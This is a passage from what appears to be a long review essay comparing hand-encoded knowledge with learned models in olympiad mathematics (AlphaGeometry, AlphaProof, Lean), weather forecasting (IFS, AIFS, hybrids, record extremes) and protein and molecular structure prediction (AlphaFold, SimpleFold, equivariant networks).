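| Engine | No extra points | Extra points without a neural network | Extra points from a trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 14 | 18 (older heuristics) | 24 (25 announced) |
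| HAGeo | 15 | 25 (random), 28 (heuristics) | Not reported |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 15 | Not reported | 30 |
| Euclid-Omni | 16 | Not reported | 22 |

All four engines solve about half the problems on their own, so extra points matter a lot, however a system chooses them. The best result comes from a language model, but only AlphaGeometry's row compares learned suggestions with another source of points on the same engine. That other source was the weak set of heuristics.

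### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

An engine built for geometry does not help with the olympiad's other three subjects, algebra, number theory and combinatorics. Ju and Dong (2026) note in *AI for Mathematics* that systems like AlphaGeometry depend on an engine built for one field and may not transfer to other areas of mathematics without substantial changes. Google DeepMind used AlphaProof, which works in Lean, for those three subjects.

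Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. The user builds a proof with commands called tactics. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", for example, one tactic assumes that P and Q are both true, and another splits the goal into two smaller goals, Q and P. Both are already assumed, so the proof is complete. Lean turns the tactics into one object containing the whole argument, and a core program called the kernel checks that object against the rules of logic. A faulty tactic can produce a bad proof, but the kernel will reject it. AlphaGeometry had no comparable second check, and its error in the 2020 problem went unnoticed until other researchers read the proof.

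In AlphaProof, a neural network suggests tactics and estimates how hard the remaining goals are, while a tree search adapted from AlphaZero explores the possibilities. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe its training in three stages:

1. The network learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics.
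2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics.
3. It tried to prove or disprove problems by itself, and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted.

The third stage needed far more formal problems than people had ever written, so a language model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal ones. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the attempt correctly in either case. AlphaProof learns from the result of that check as AlphaZero learns from the result of a game, so it can train on millions of problems without an expert to mark the answers.

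At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language, after adding one point to the diagram. AlphaProof solved three of the other five problems, including one that only five contestants solved, but failed on the two combinatorics problems. It took two to three days for each problem it solved, while the contestants had four and a half hours for three problems.

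People had encoded a lot of the knowledge behind this result. Experts translated the problems by hand. Mathlib supplied definitions, theorems and tactics, and the team added about 100 elementary theorems. AlphaProof did not attempt geometry because Mathlib lacked much of what olympiad geometry requires.

### Gold medals without a symbolic engine

A year later, the formal language was no longer necessary. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that a version of Google's Gemini model scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 olympiad. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and the olympiad's graders marked them. OpenAI also reported 35 points for an experimental model. According to The Himalaya Times (2025), three former medallists graded that model's proofs.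 The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) describes both systems as general-purpose reasoning models.

In July 2026 a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored all 42 points at the maths Olympiad (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The Standard also reports that Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four scored 42. Language models had improved quickly. In Trinh and colleagues' test, GPT-4 had solved none of the 30 geometry problems on its own, and early in 2025 Chervonyi and colleagues still gave OpenAI's o1 zero out of 50.

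The 2025 Gemini result is strong evidence that expert performance at the olympiad does not require a hand-built symbolic engine. It does not show that human knowledge was unnecessary, because Gemini had access to a selected collection of high-quality solutions and its instructions included general hints on approaching olympiad problems. But that knowledge was in ordinary language, which mathematicians write anyway, and nobody had to turn it into rules.

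Encoding geometric knowledge still saves a lot of computation. HAGeo required no training and solved each of the 2024 and 2025 geometry problems in under 20 seconds on one 64-core machine without a GPU.

### What Lean still does

Someone still has to decide whether a proof in ordinary language is correct. At the olympiad, experienced graders check six short proofs per contestant. A research proof can be much longer, few people may be qualified to read it, and a language model can produce more proofs than they have time to check. Lean's kernel can check every step of a proof written in Lean, whether a person or a model wrote it. Luong and Lockhart expect the most useful systems to combine fluent language with formal verification.

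Some results in research mathematics need only a simple verifier. Ju and Dong describe FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and a fixed function scores the program's output. FunSearch found larger cap sets than mathematicians had known before. A cap set is a collection of points in a certain kind of finite space with no three on a line. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, improved the best known result on how many equal balls can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. In both cases people wrote only the test, and the system found the construction. This approach works when a short calculation can confirm that an example has the right properties. A theorem about infinitely many cases needs a proof, and checking the proof takes a system like Lean.

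Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. A correct proof of a mistranslated theorem is harmless in AlphaProof's training, but it is a serious error when someone wants to know whether the original theorem is true. Translation was still unreliable when Chervonyi and colleagues used Gemini to help convert olympiad problems into AlphaGeometry2's language, succeeding with 33 of 44. Duan and colleagues had less success with GPT-4o, which produced usable translations of fewer than 20 percent of their problems without manual corrections. Newer models are probably better at this, but an expert who wants to rely on a Lean proof still has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

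## Weather forecasting: physical equations, learned models and combinations

The equations that govern moving air are well established, but no computer can solve them exactly for the whole atmosphere, so weather services have relied on approximate solutions since the 1950s. In about 2022, neural networks trained on past weather began to match these physics models on average scores, and they later beat them. The debate is now mostly about how the networks perform in extreme weather and in conditions that their training data don't contain.

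### Three ways to compute a forecast

The best-known physics model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It describes the atmosphere at 137 levels, on a grid with points about 9 km apart. Its equations give how fast temperature, wind and other quantities are changing at each point. The program uses these rates to update every value in steps of 450 seconds, so a 15-day forecast takes 2,880 steps. Clouds and turbulence are often smaller than the grid spacing, so experts have written simplified formulas for their average effect. ECMWF runs the model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions to produce an ensemble of forecasts. If 20 of the 50 members produce rain, the chance of rain is about 40 percent.

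ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), contains no equations of motion. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and outputs the state six hours from now. Repeating this step 40 times, with each output fed back in as input, gives a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on one graphics processor. The network was first trained on weather data for 1979 to 2022, then on its own output up to three days ahead so that it learned to cope with its own errors. One version of AIFS produces a single forecast and was trained to minimize squared error, while another produces an ensemble and was trained using a score for probability forecasts.

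NeuralGCM is a hybrid in which a conventional program solves the equations for large-scale motion and a neural network replaces the experts' formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes. *Benchmarking Atmospheric Circulation Variability in an AI Emulator* (Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training compared NeuralGCM's forecasts of up to five days with the actual weather. This works because gradient descent can trace an error back through the equations to the network's parameters, so LeCun's objection to logical rules doesn't apply to these equations.

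Even AIFS now has a little physics built into its structure. Its earlier version sometimes predicted negative rainfall, or more convective rain (rain from rising warm air) than total rain. ECMWF changed the network's last step so that any negative rainfall becomes zero and convective rain is a fraction of the total. The new version's rain forecasts gave about a day of extra warning. When Moldovan and colleagues retrained the model without the zero limit on total rainfall, its rain forecasts were only about as good as the old version's, so the limit was responsible for most of the improvement. It probably helped because the old network had to output exactly zero for a dry place, while the new one can output any negative number to mean "no rain". For wind and temperature higher up, most of the improvement came from adding more years of training data.

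### AIFS and the IFS compared

AIFS now beats the IFS on most measures. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that its errors are 5 to 15 percent lower for most variables, in forecasts of up to 15 days. AIFS also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better, although it tends to underestimate their strength. It achieved these results even though the IFS had just had its largest annual improvement in skill for over a decade.

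Surface wind is an exception. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared both ensembles with measurements from more than 9,000 weather stations in autumn 2025. It used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a forecast's probability distribution is from the observed value. AIFS scored about 4 percent worse than the IFS at every lead time. Its coarser grid, with points about 30 km apart, may explain part of the gap. Both systems did worse than a baseline that used the station's last 50 wind measurements as the forecast.

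Weather services usually correct raw forecasts before issuing them, so Kocsis and Baran did the same. Their main method replaces the ensemble at each station with a bell curve, cut off at zero because wind speed can't be negative. Two formulas set its position and width:

μ = a + b² × (ensemble mean)

σ² = c² + d² × (ensemble variance)

The method fits a, b, c and d to the previous 60 days. For example, if the wind at a sheltered station has consistently been 20 percent weaker than forecast, b² will be near 0.8. With this correction, both systems beat the baseline for the first 11 days, and the IFS remained significantly better than AIFS only for the first four days and on day 15. Most of AIFS's deficit therefore came from regular errors that the four fitted numbers could correct.

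ECMWF upgraded both models in May 2026, so the two comparisons apply to earlier versions. The comparisons also use different reference data. ECMWF's figure covers many variables and much of the atmosphere, while Kocsis and Baran used only surface stations.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

A physics model applies the same equations at 45 °C as at 35 °C, whereas a network whose training data include no 45 °C readings from a particular place may have no sound basis for predicting that temperature there. Encoded physics should therefore have its greatest advantage in record-breaking weather, and early results supported this.

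*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review by Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), describes the largest study, by Zhang and colleagues (2026). They collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which the weather at a grid point broke the record for the training period, including about 163,000 heat records over land in 2020 alone. Three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly beat the IFS when all weather was counted, but the IFS did better on the records at nearly all forecast ranges. The learned models also fell further short the more an event exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a limited ability to extrapolate. A 2025 study of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave had a similar but milder result, with GraphCast and Pangu-Weather about as accurate as the IFS locally but less accurate over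 the whole region and period.

Another explanation, unrelated to extrapolation, is that a model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and an average is rarely extreme. Suppose summer afternoons in a town average 30 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and a physics model's forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 °C, whatever the weather. If someone trains a correction to these forecasts on squared error, the best correction moves every forecast a fifth of the way back towards 30 °C, because a very hot forecast is more often too high than too low. This lowers the root-mean-square error, which is the measure used in the table.

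| Forecast | Error over all days | Average forecast for a day that reaches 42 °C | Error on such days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics model | 2.0 °C | 42.0 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Same forecasts after the correction | 1.8 °C | 39.6 °C | 2.9 °C |

The corrected forecasts are better overall and worse on the hottest days, although both sets contain the same information. Scoring only the days that turned out to be records has a second flaw, known as the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who predicts a record every day would do well on such a test, because false alarms don't affect the score.

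Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, confirmed that the ranking of models depends on the score. They compared the IFS with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third learned model, Aurora, on record-breaking weather events from 2022. The IFS missed fewer records than the learned models but raised more false alarms. It tended to do best when only observed records counted, and the learned models generally did better on scores that also penalize false alarms.

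No score is neutral between misses and false alarms. One score in the study penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. If the record is 40 °C, forecasting 39 °C for a day that reaches 41 °C brings a penalty of one point, but forecasting 41 °C for a day that reaches 39 °C brings a penalty of three. This favors cautious forecasts, such as those of a model trained on squared error. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) therefore recalibrated every model's forecasts in the same way before scoring them. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed for records. This is good evidence of how much information the forecasts contain, but users receive them without this ideal recalibration.

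Comparing ensembles with ensembles is fairer, because an ensemble can give a record a 20 percent chance without predicting it outright. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They tested two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2. Their main measure for records was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record fell, 0 if not). For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24 percent better than the IFS ensemble and GenCast 21 percent better. A statistical correction improved the IFS by only 14 percent. Depending on the forecast range, 39 to 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every member of the raw IFS ensemble, compared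 with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2.

These results depend on which data set is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of current conditions, which contained about 796,000 heat records for 2022. ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, contained about 623,000, and only 317,000 appeared in both. Measured against ERA5, the learned models lost most of their lead, and the IFS had better Brier scores for records at some forecast ranges. Measured against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models were ahead again, by 7 to 19 percent. The station result deserves the most weight because neither learned model had trained directly on those readings.

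In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four learned ensembles, mainly against ERA5, and reached a similar conclusion. The learned models beat the IFS ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every forecast range. Their advantage on heat grew as records were broken by wider margins, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues had found, while their advantage on wind shrank as the margins widened. Part of the advantage on heat came from the IFS predicting extreme records too often, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted records too rarely. The choice of reference data probably explains some of this disagreement, since the same forecasts will seem to predict records too rarely when the reference data contain more of them.

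In their November 2026 review, Messori and colleagues still conclude that physics models are better at forecasting record-breaking weather. The review covers 73 peer-reviewed papers and no preprints, and they note that almost all the studies of records used models trained on squared error. For heat records, the two ensemble studies are therefore better evidence than the review's conclusion. The review is more convincing on peak storm winds and tropical cyclone intensity, where physics models usually still do better. The equations may not be the reason, because learned models that have finer grids, or that generate realistic detail instead of an average, often outperform physics models on wind and rain.

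Forecasting record-breaking local weather also may not require a model to extrapolate much. GraphCast and AIFS forecast the Dubai rainstorm of 2024 up to eight days ahead, although it brought roughly twice as much rain as any event in the training data for that region. Sun and colleagues, whose work the review describes, attribute this to training data on similar storms elsewhere in the world. In an earlier experiment, they trained another model, FourCastNet, on data without strong tropical cyclones, and it predicted Category 5 storms poorly. Weather with no precedent anywhere is therefore still a good reason to encode physics, but most local records have precedents elsewhere.

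### Steering a physics model with a learned one

Learned models are at their best on broad patterns such as the jet stream, while the IFS resolves finer detail. A technique called spectral nudging combines the two by adding a term to the physics model's equations:

dx/dt = F(x) − (x − x_ML)/τ

Here x is a quantity in the physics model, such as temperature, and F(x) is the rate of change that the physical equations give. The learned model's forecast of the same quantity is x_ML, and τ sets how strongly the physics model follows that forecast. Suppose the physics model is 2.4 °C warmer than the learned one over a large region, and τ is 12 hours. The extra term then cools the region by 0.2 °C an hour, in addition to any change from the physical equations, and weakens as the gap closes. If nothing else changed, 37 percent of the gap would remain after 12 hours.

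Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026) at ECMWF were the first to apply nudging to a whole ensemble, in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*. They paired each of the 50 IFS members with a member of a low-resolution AIFS ensemble and set τ to 12 hours. They nudged only temperature and the rotation of the wind, only below the stratosphere and in patterns wider than about 2,000 km, and left smaller patterns to the physical equations. They ran 207 forecasts between October 2025 and May 2026, with and without nudging, from the same starting conditions.

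Nudging extended the range of useful forecasts by about half a day outside the tropics and by up to two days in the tropics. It gained 12 to 24 hours in predicting tropical cyclone tracks three to six days ahead. It improved forecasts of conditions at surface stations much less, typically by 1 to 3 percent. The nudged IFS took about 9 percent more computation, plus a small amount for the AIFS forecasts. The table compares the two IFS ensembles with the operational AIFS ensemble.

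| Forecast | IFS | Nudged IFS | AIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and temperature aloft | Worst | Close to AIFS | Best or nearly so |
| Surface wind, Northern Hemisphere | Close to the nudged IFS | Best | Clearly worst |
| Surface temperature, Northern Hemisphere | Worst | Slightly better than the IFS | Clearly best |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Worst | Better than the IFS | Best |
| Underestimate of cyclones' maximum wind | 10 to 15 knots | 10 to 15 knots | 23 to 30 knots |

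Nudging uses a learned forecast to correct the equations, whereas in the medical systems that let a rule veto a language model, encoded knowledge corrects learned output. The two IFS ensembles differ only in the nudging, so the experiment isolates the effect of adding the learned forecast. It shows less clearly what the equations add to AIFS, because the IFS also has a grid about three times as fine.

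Much of the research on hybrids has the same gap. Messori and colleagues report that hybrids deliver some of the largest and most consistent gains for extreme weather. Most of these systems use machine learning to correct a physics model's output, and they are usually compared with the uncorrected output. Such studies show that learning improves a physics model, but not that the hybrid beats a purely learned model. ECMWF's 2025 contest in forecasting several weeks ahead produced one stronger result. A system that applied learned corrections to both the ECMWF physics model and AIFS came first for all variables and ranges, ahead of six forecasting centers and AIFS alone.

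The US weather agency NOAA uses a simpler combination that pools two ensembles. According to Carrier Management (2026), its hybrid system has 62 members, 31 from a physics model and 31 from a learned model based on GraphCast. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the combined ensemble consistently outperforms either half. This finding came from initial testing, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). Pooling helps when the two halves make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Some of the gain may also come from having twice as many members. The learned half needs 9 percent of the physics ensemble's computing resources and gives useful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead.

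### NeuralGCM in a warmer world

Climate change will eventually produce conditions outside the training data, where NeuralGCM's built-in equations should help. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. They ran NeuralGCM from 1979 to 2014 with the sea surface 2 °C and then 4 °C warmer everywhere, and compared it with seven physics-based climate models that had simulated the 4 °C case.

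For each degree of sea warming, the air near the surface warmed by 1.05 °C on average in the physics models. In NeuralGCM, it warmed by 0.97 °C per degree in the 2 °C experiment but only 0.75 °C per degree in the 4 °C experiment. Some shortfall was expected, because NeuralGCM does not simulate how the land responds to warming. Global rainfall rose by about 4.1 percent per degree in NeuralGCM and 3.4 percent in the physics models. These averages are fairly close for a model trained only on recent weather.

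However, NeuralGCM cooled the air high above the tropics by an amount that Chen and colleagues consider probably unphysical. It also moved the southern jet stream towards the equator, while the physics models moved it towards the pole. Chen and colleagues suggest that the equations help NeuralGCM cope with unfamiliar conditions, but they did not test a fully learned model for comparison. The physics models are also an imperfect standard, because nobody has observed such a world.

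Baxter and colleagues compared NeuralGCM with a fully learned model, ACE2, but only in the climate of recent decades. Both models reproduced processes that last days or weeks but failed on the quasi-biennial oscillation, a reversal of the winds high above the equator that repeats about every 28 months. None of ACE2's 37 runs had a regular oscillation, and in NeuralGCM's runs the wind tended to get stuck blowing in one direction. One likely reason is that training rewarded accuracy over hours or days, and over that time such a slow process makes almost no difference to the loss. NeuralGCM's equations did not make up for this. Many physics models get the oscillation wrong too. One reproduced the 28-month rhythm with the help of carefully tuned formulas for small atmospheric waves and twice as many vertical levels, but its winds were still too weak.

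### Physics in the training data

AIFS contains no equations of motion, but it learned from data that a physics model helped to produce. It trained first on ERA5, which uses reanalysis to estimate hourly temperature and wind since 1979, including where nobody measured them. In reanalysis, a physics model makes a short forecast, observations from satellites, balloons and weather stations correct it, and the corrected state becomes the start of the next short forecast. Where there are few observations, the values depend heavily on the model, which for ERA5 was an older version of the IFS. AIFS later trained on ECMWF's operational analyses, which newer versions of the IFS had helped to produce, and it still starts every forecast from such an analysis.

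AlphaGeometry's network and the first Stockfish networks also learned from the output of hand-written programs. In weather forecasting, the training data also contain information from observations that the physics model lacks, which helps explain how a network can outperform the physics model used to produce those data. The network also learns that model's errors. Wessel and colleagues tested a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5. It clearly beat the IFS when scored against ERA5 but came last when scored against ECMWF's operational analysis.

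AIFS is therefore strong evidence that a good forecasting program doesn't need to contain the equations of motion, but much weaker evidence that forecasting can do without encoded physics altogether, because assembling its training data required a model with those equations written into it. A better test would be a network that learns from raw observations and starts its forecasts from them. Wessel and colleagues cite the first attempts, from 2024 and 2025, but note that most learned models still rely on a physics-based system for their starting conditions. If a network with no reanalysis in its training matched AIFS, it would show that encoded physics is unnecessary even in the data.

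## Proteins and molecules: building symmetry in or letting the model learn it

Rotating a molecule in empty space leaves its energy unchanged, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. This symmetry is exact, whereas the equations of the atmosphere become approximate once a program puts them on a grid. Programmers can encode it without interviewing an expert, and no new data will overturn it. Some of the most accurate recent models of proteins and molecules still learn it from examples instead of having it built in, even though it should help a network as much as any encoded knowledge could.

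### Invariance, equivariance and rotated copies

If two atoms lie on the x-axis, slightly further apart than their resting distance, the bond pulls the right-hand atom to the left with a force of, say, (−2, 0, 0). Rotating the pair by 90 degrees onto the y-axis leaves the energy unchanged, but the force on that atom turns with the pair and becomes (0, −2, 0). If x is the atoms' positions and R is the rotation, the energy e satisfies e(Rx) = e(x), which is called invariance, and the forces f satisfy f(Rx) = R f(x), which is called equivariance.

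A network can guarantee both. Suppose it takes only the distance between the two atoms as input and outputs an energy and the strength of the pull, and the program always points the pull along the line between the atoms. Rotating the pair doesn't change the distance, so the energy and strength stay the same and the pull rotates with the atoms. For larger molecules, equivariant networks pass vectors and more complicated directional quantities through their layers and combine them only in ways that rotate correctly. This rules out every function that breaks the symmetry, so by the logic of the sample bound, the network should need fewer examples.

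The alternative is data augmentation. An ordinary network trains on the raw coordinates of each molecule in random orientations, with the forces rotated to match, and learns the symmetry approximately.

*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates how many rotated copies a network needs to learn rotational symmetry from data. It assumes that the atoms that matter lie within 4 ångströms (Å, a ten-billionth of a meter) and that the network needs examples about 0.1 Å apart. A sphere of that radius has an area of 4π × 4², or about 200 Å², so one example for each patch of 0.1 by 0.1 Å makes about 20,000. This is feasible because a large data set already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations. Learning that the order in which a program lists the atoms makes no difference would be much harder, since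 thirty neighbors can appear in 30! orders, a number with 33 digits. Nearly every model therefore has this knowledge built in. Models that researchers call "unconstrained" still contain it and usually drop only the guarantee about rotation.

### What AlphaFold 2 built in

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In CASP14, a blind contest held in 2020, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method, according to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. They credited its accuracy to the knowledge in its design, which came in several forms:

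- Evolution. The input includes an alignment, a table that lines up the sequences of related proteins. If two positions tend to mutate together, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein.
- Distances. The network keeps a record for every pair of amino acids and updates the records in groups of three, because the distances between any three points have to fit together as a triangle.
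- Rotation. The stage that builds the structure uses geometry-aware attention, which compares positions within each amino acid's own frame of reference. Turning the whole protein therefore changes nothing.
- Chemistry. Late in training, a penalty discourages impossible bonds, and a conventional physics program tidies up the finished structure.

Jumper and colleagues also retrained the network with various parts removed and scored the results on 87 pieces of protein from the contest and 2,261 other protein chains. Some of the encoded parts mattered more than others. Either of the network's two kinds of triangle update gave high accuracy alone, but accuracy was higher with both. The physics program removed impossible bonds without making the structures more accurate. Feeding the network's output back through it several times and training it on its own most confident predictions both helped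 considerably, though neither technique encodes any knowledge of proteins.

The rotational guarantee also mattered less than its prominence in the design suggested. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure-building stage had "only a modest effect" on accuracy.

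### What AlphaFold 3 took out

AlphaFold 3 also predicts DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, which do not fit a design based on amino acids. Its builders kept the pairwise records but gave the alignments a smaller role. They replaced the structure-building stage with a diffusion module, which has no frames of reference, no penalties for impossible bonds and no built-in guarantee that rotating the input rotates the output to match. Training puts known structures in random orientations and adds random noise to their coordinates, and the module learns to recover the true coordinates. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. The review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* observes that this stage discards almost everything people had thought made AlphaFold 2 successful.

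AlphaFold 3 was nevertheless more accurate than its predecessor, even on single proteins. This is strong evidence that expert-level structure prediction is possible without a guarantee about rotation. It doesn't show that removing the guarantee helped, because so much else changed at the same time.

AlphaFold 3 made new kinds of errors. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. On a benchmark of 428 proteins with small molecules attached, AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong in 4.4 percent of cases, although its input included a reference shape with the correct handedness. It sometimes placed atoms or whole chains on top of each other. It also predicted orderly structure in parts of proteins that have no fixed shape.

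The lack of built-in rotational symmetry cannot explain AlphaFold 3's handedness errors, because rotating a molecule does not change its handedness. AlphaFold 2 got handedness right mainly because its loss function measured errors within each amino acid's frame, and AlphaFold 3 no longer has those frames. But AlphaFold 2 did not predict small molecules, so it has no error rate to compare with the 4.4 percent.

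Abramson and colleagues reduced these errors partly by reintroducing encoded knowledge as a check. AlphaFold 3 produced 25 candidate structures for each benchmark case, and a fixed rule divided a candidate's score by 100 if its small molecule had the wrong handedness or collided with the protein. The 4.4 percent figure already includes the effect of this rule. To reduce the invented structure, they trained AlphaFold 3 on predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2, so it learned from the output of a model with more built-in knowledge.

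### SimpleFold

Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes further, using only general-purpose transformer layers, without alignments, triangle updates or built-in rotational symmetry. The model was trained on randomly rotated structures. The table compares average TM-scores, which measure how well the overall shape matches on a scale from 0 to 1. ESMFold is an earlier model that also replaces alignments with the output of a language model trained on protein sequences.

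| Model | Alignments | Built-in geometry | CAMEO22 (183 proteins) | CASP14 (70 proteins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | No | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

On CASP14, the harder test, SimpleFold is far behind AlphaFold 2. But ESMFold is even further behind, despite its built-in geometry, so the gap probably has more to do with AlphaFold 2's use of alignments than with geometry. ESMFold and the largest SimpleFold each beat the other on one test by a small margin.

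SimpleFold depends on encoded knowledge more than its architecture suggests. Only about 160,000 of its roughly 9 million training structures came from experiments. The rest were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, so SimpleFold learned its geometry largely from networks that had geometry built in. AIFS similarly learned from data that a physics model had helped to produce. A rule-based chemistry program also supplies SimpleFold with a reference shape for each amino acid.

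### Does the advantage grow or shrink with computation?

Chemists simulate how molecules move by repeatedly calculating the force on every atom. Quantum-mechanical programs do this accurately but slowly, so researchers train neural networks to imitate them. These networks are a good test of Sutton's lesson because the programs can generate a lot of training data.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples. For each kind, the error was roughly proportional to C^(−γ), where C is the computation used in training, so a larger γ means the error falls faster as C grows.

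| Network | What its design handles | γ | Fall in error with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Nothing about rotation | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Arrows that rotate correctly | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More complicated directional quantities | 0.403 | 60% |

On these figures, the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with computation, the opposite of what one would expect from Sutton's lesson. Adding rotated copies to the training data did not help the plain network catch up. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained it on 1 percent of the data for 100 passes, this augmentation prevented overfitting but left γ at 0.14. A penalty for breaking the symmetry didn't change γ either, and it required six times the computation.

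However, the four networks differ in more than symmetry. EGNN and GemNet-OC both build in exact rotational symmetry, yet their slopes are far apart, so other design choices must matter a lot. The plain network was also a weak baseline, since adding layers made it worse but improved the equivariant ones.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) made a more carefully matched comparison, between an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one that resembled it as closely as possible. The models predicted how solid objects move and collide, a task with the same rotational symmetry. With few training examples the equivariant model was much better, but augmentation closed that gap when training repeated the examples thousands of times. With unlimited examples, the equivariant model's error was about half the ordinary one's at every compute budget from 10¹⁶ to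 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The two models' errors fell at statistically indistinguishable rates as compute increased, so the advantage did not clearly grow or shrink.

At the ordinary transformer's slope of 0.268, halving the error takes about 13 times as much computation. An equivariant network would need much less, but computation here is measured in operations rather than hours. Equivariant networks use many small operations that graphics processors handle inefficiently, and in this study two models with the same number of operations could differ tenfold in training time.

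### A stronger unconstrained network

Bigi and colleagues' results make Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's steep slopes harder to interpret. They compared PET, an unconstrained transformer, with several equivariant networks, including eSEN. On a benchmark for predicting which crystals are stable, a PET model with 730 million parameters had an F1 score of 0.924, compared with 0.925 for eSEN. On molecules, a PET model with 190 million parameters had lower errors than eSEN on 12 of 14 measures. For one large group of molecules, its average force error was 3.5 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, compared with 4.2 for eSEN. This PET model was trained for three times as many passes through the data as eSEN, but each pass took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues think the total was similar.

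So eSEN, which easily beat the plain network, lost most comparisons with a better unconstrained one. This suggests that part of the difference between Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's slopes came from the plain network's other weaknesses. It doesn't refute those slopes, because Bigi and colleagues did not measure any.

A model that respects a symmetry only approximately can still give a qualitatively wrong result. In one crystal form of titanium, each atom's surroundings are so symmetrical that the forces on it cancel, but the arrangement is unstable at low temperature. An equivariant model predicts forces of exactly zero, so a program that looks for the nearest stable arrangement leaves the crystal unchanged. PET's small errors made the crystal collapse into a different form. The collapse is physically plausible, since the new form is more stable, but it is a nuisance for anyone studying the original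 crystal. Averaging PET's predictions over many rotations only delayed the collapse, while removing every force that would break the crystal's known symmetry prevented it. That fix again applies an exact rule to a learned model's output.

The standard version of PET computes forces as the slope of the predicted energy, which guarantees that a simulation conserves energy. Versions that predict forces directly run two to three times as fast, but they often did worse in practical calculations, such as those of a crystal's vibrations, even when their test errors were as low. The case for leaving out rotational symmetry therefore doesn't extend to energy conservation.

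### Why true knowledge might not help

The physicist Kyle Cranmer offered a general explanation in a 2025 essay. Building true knowledge into a network can fail to help because it makes the network harder to train, and nobody can yet predict when this will happen.

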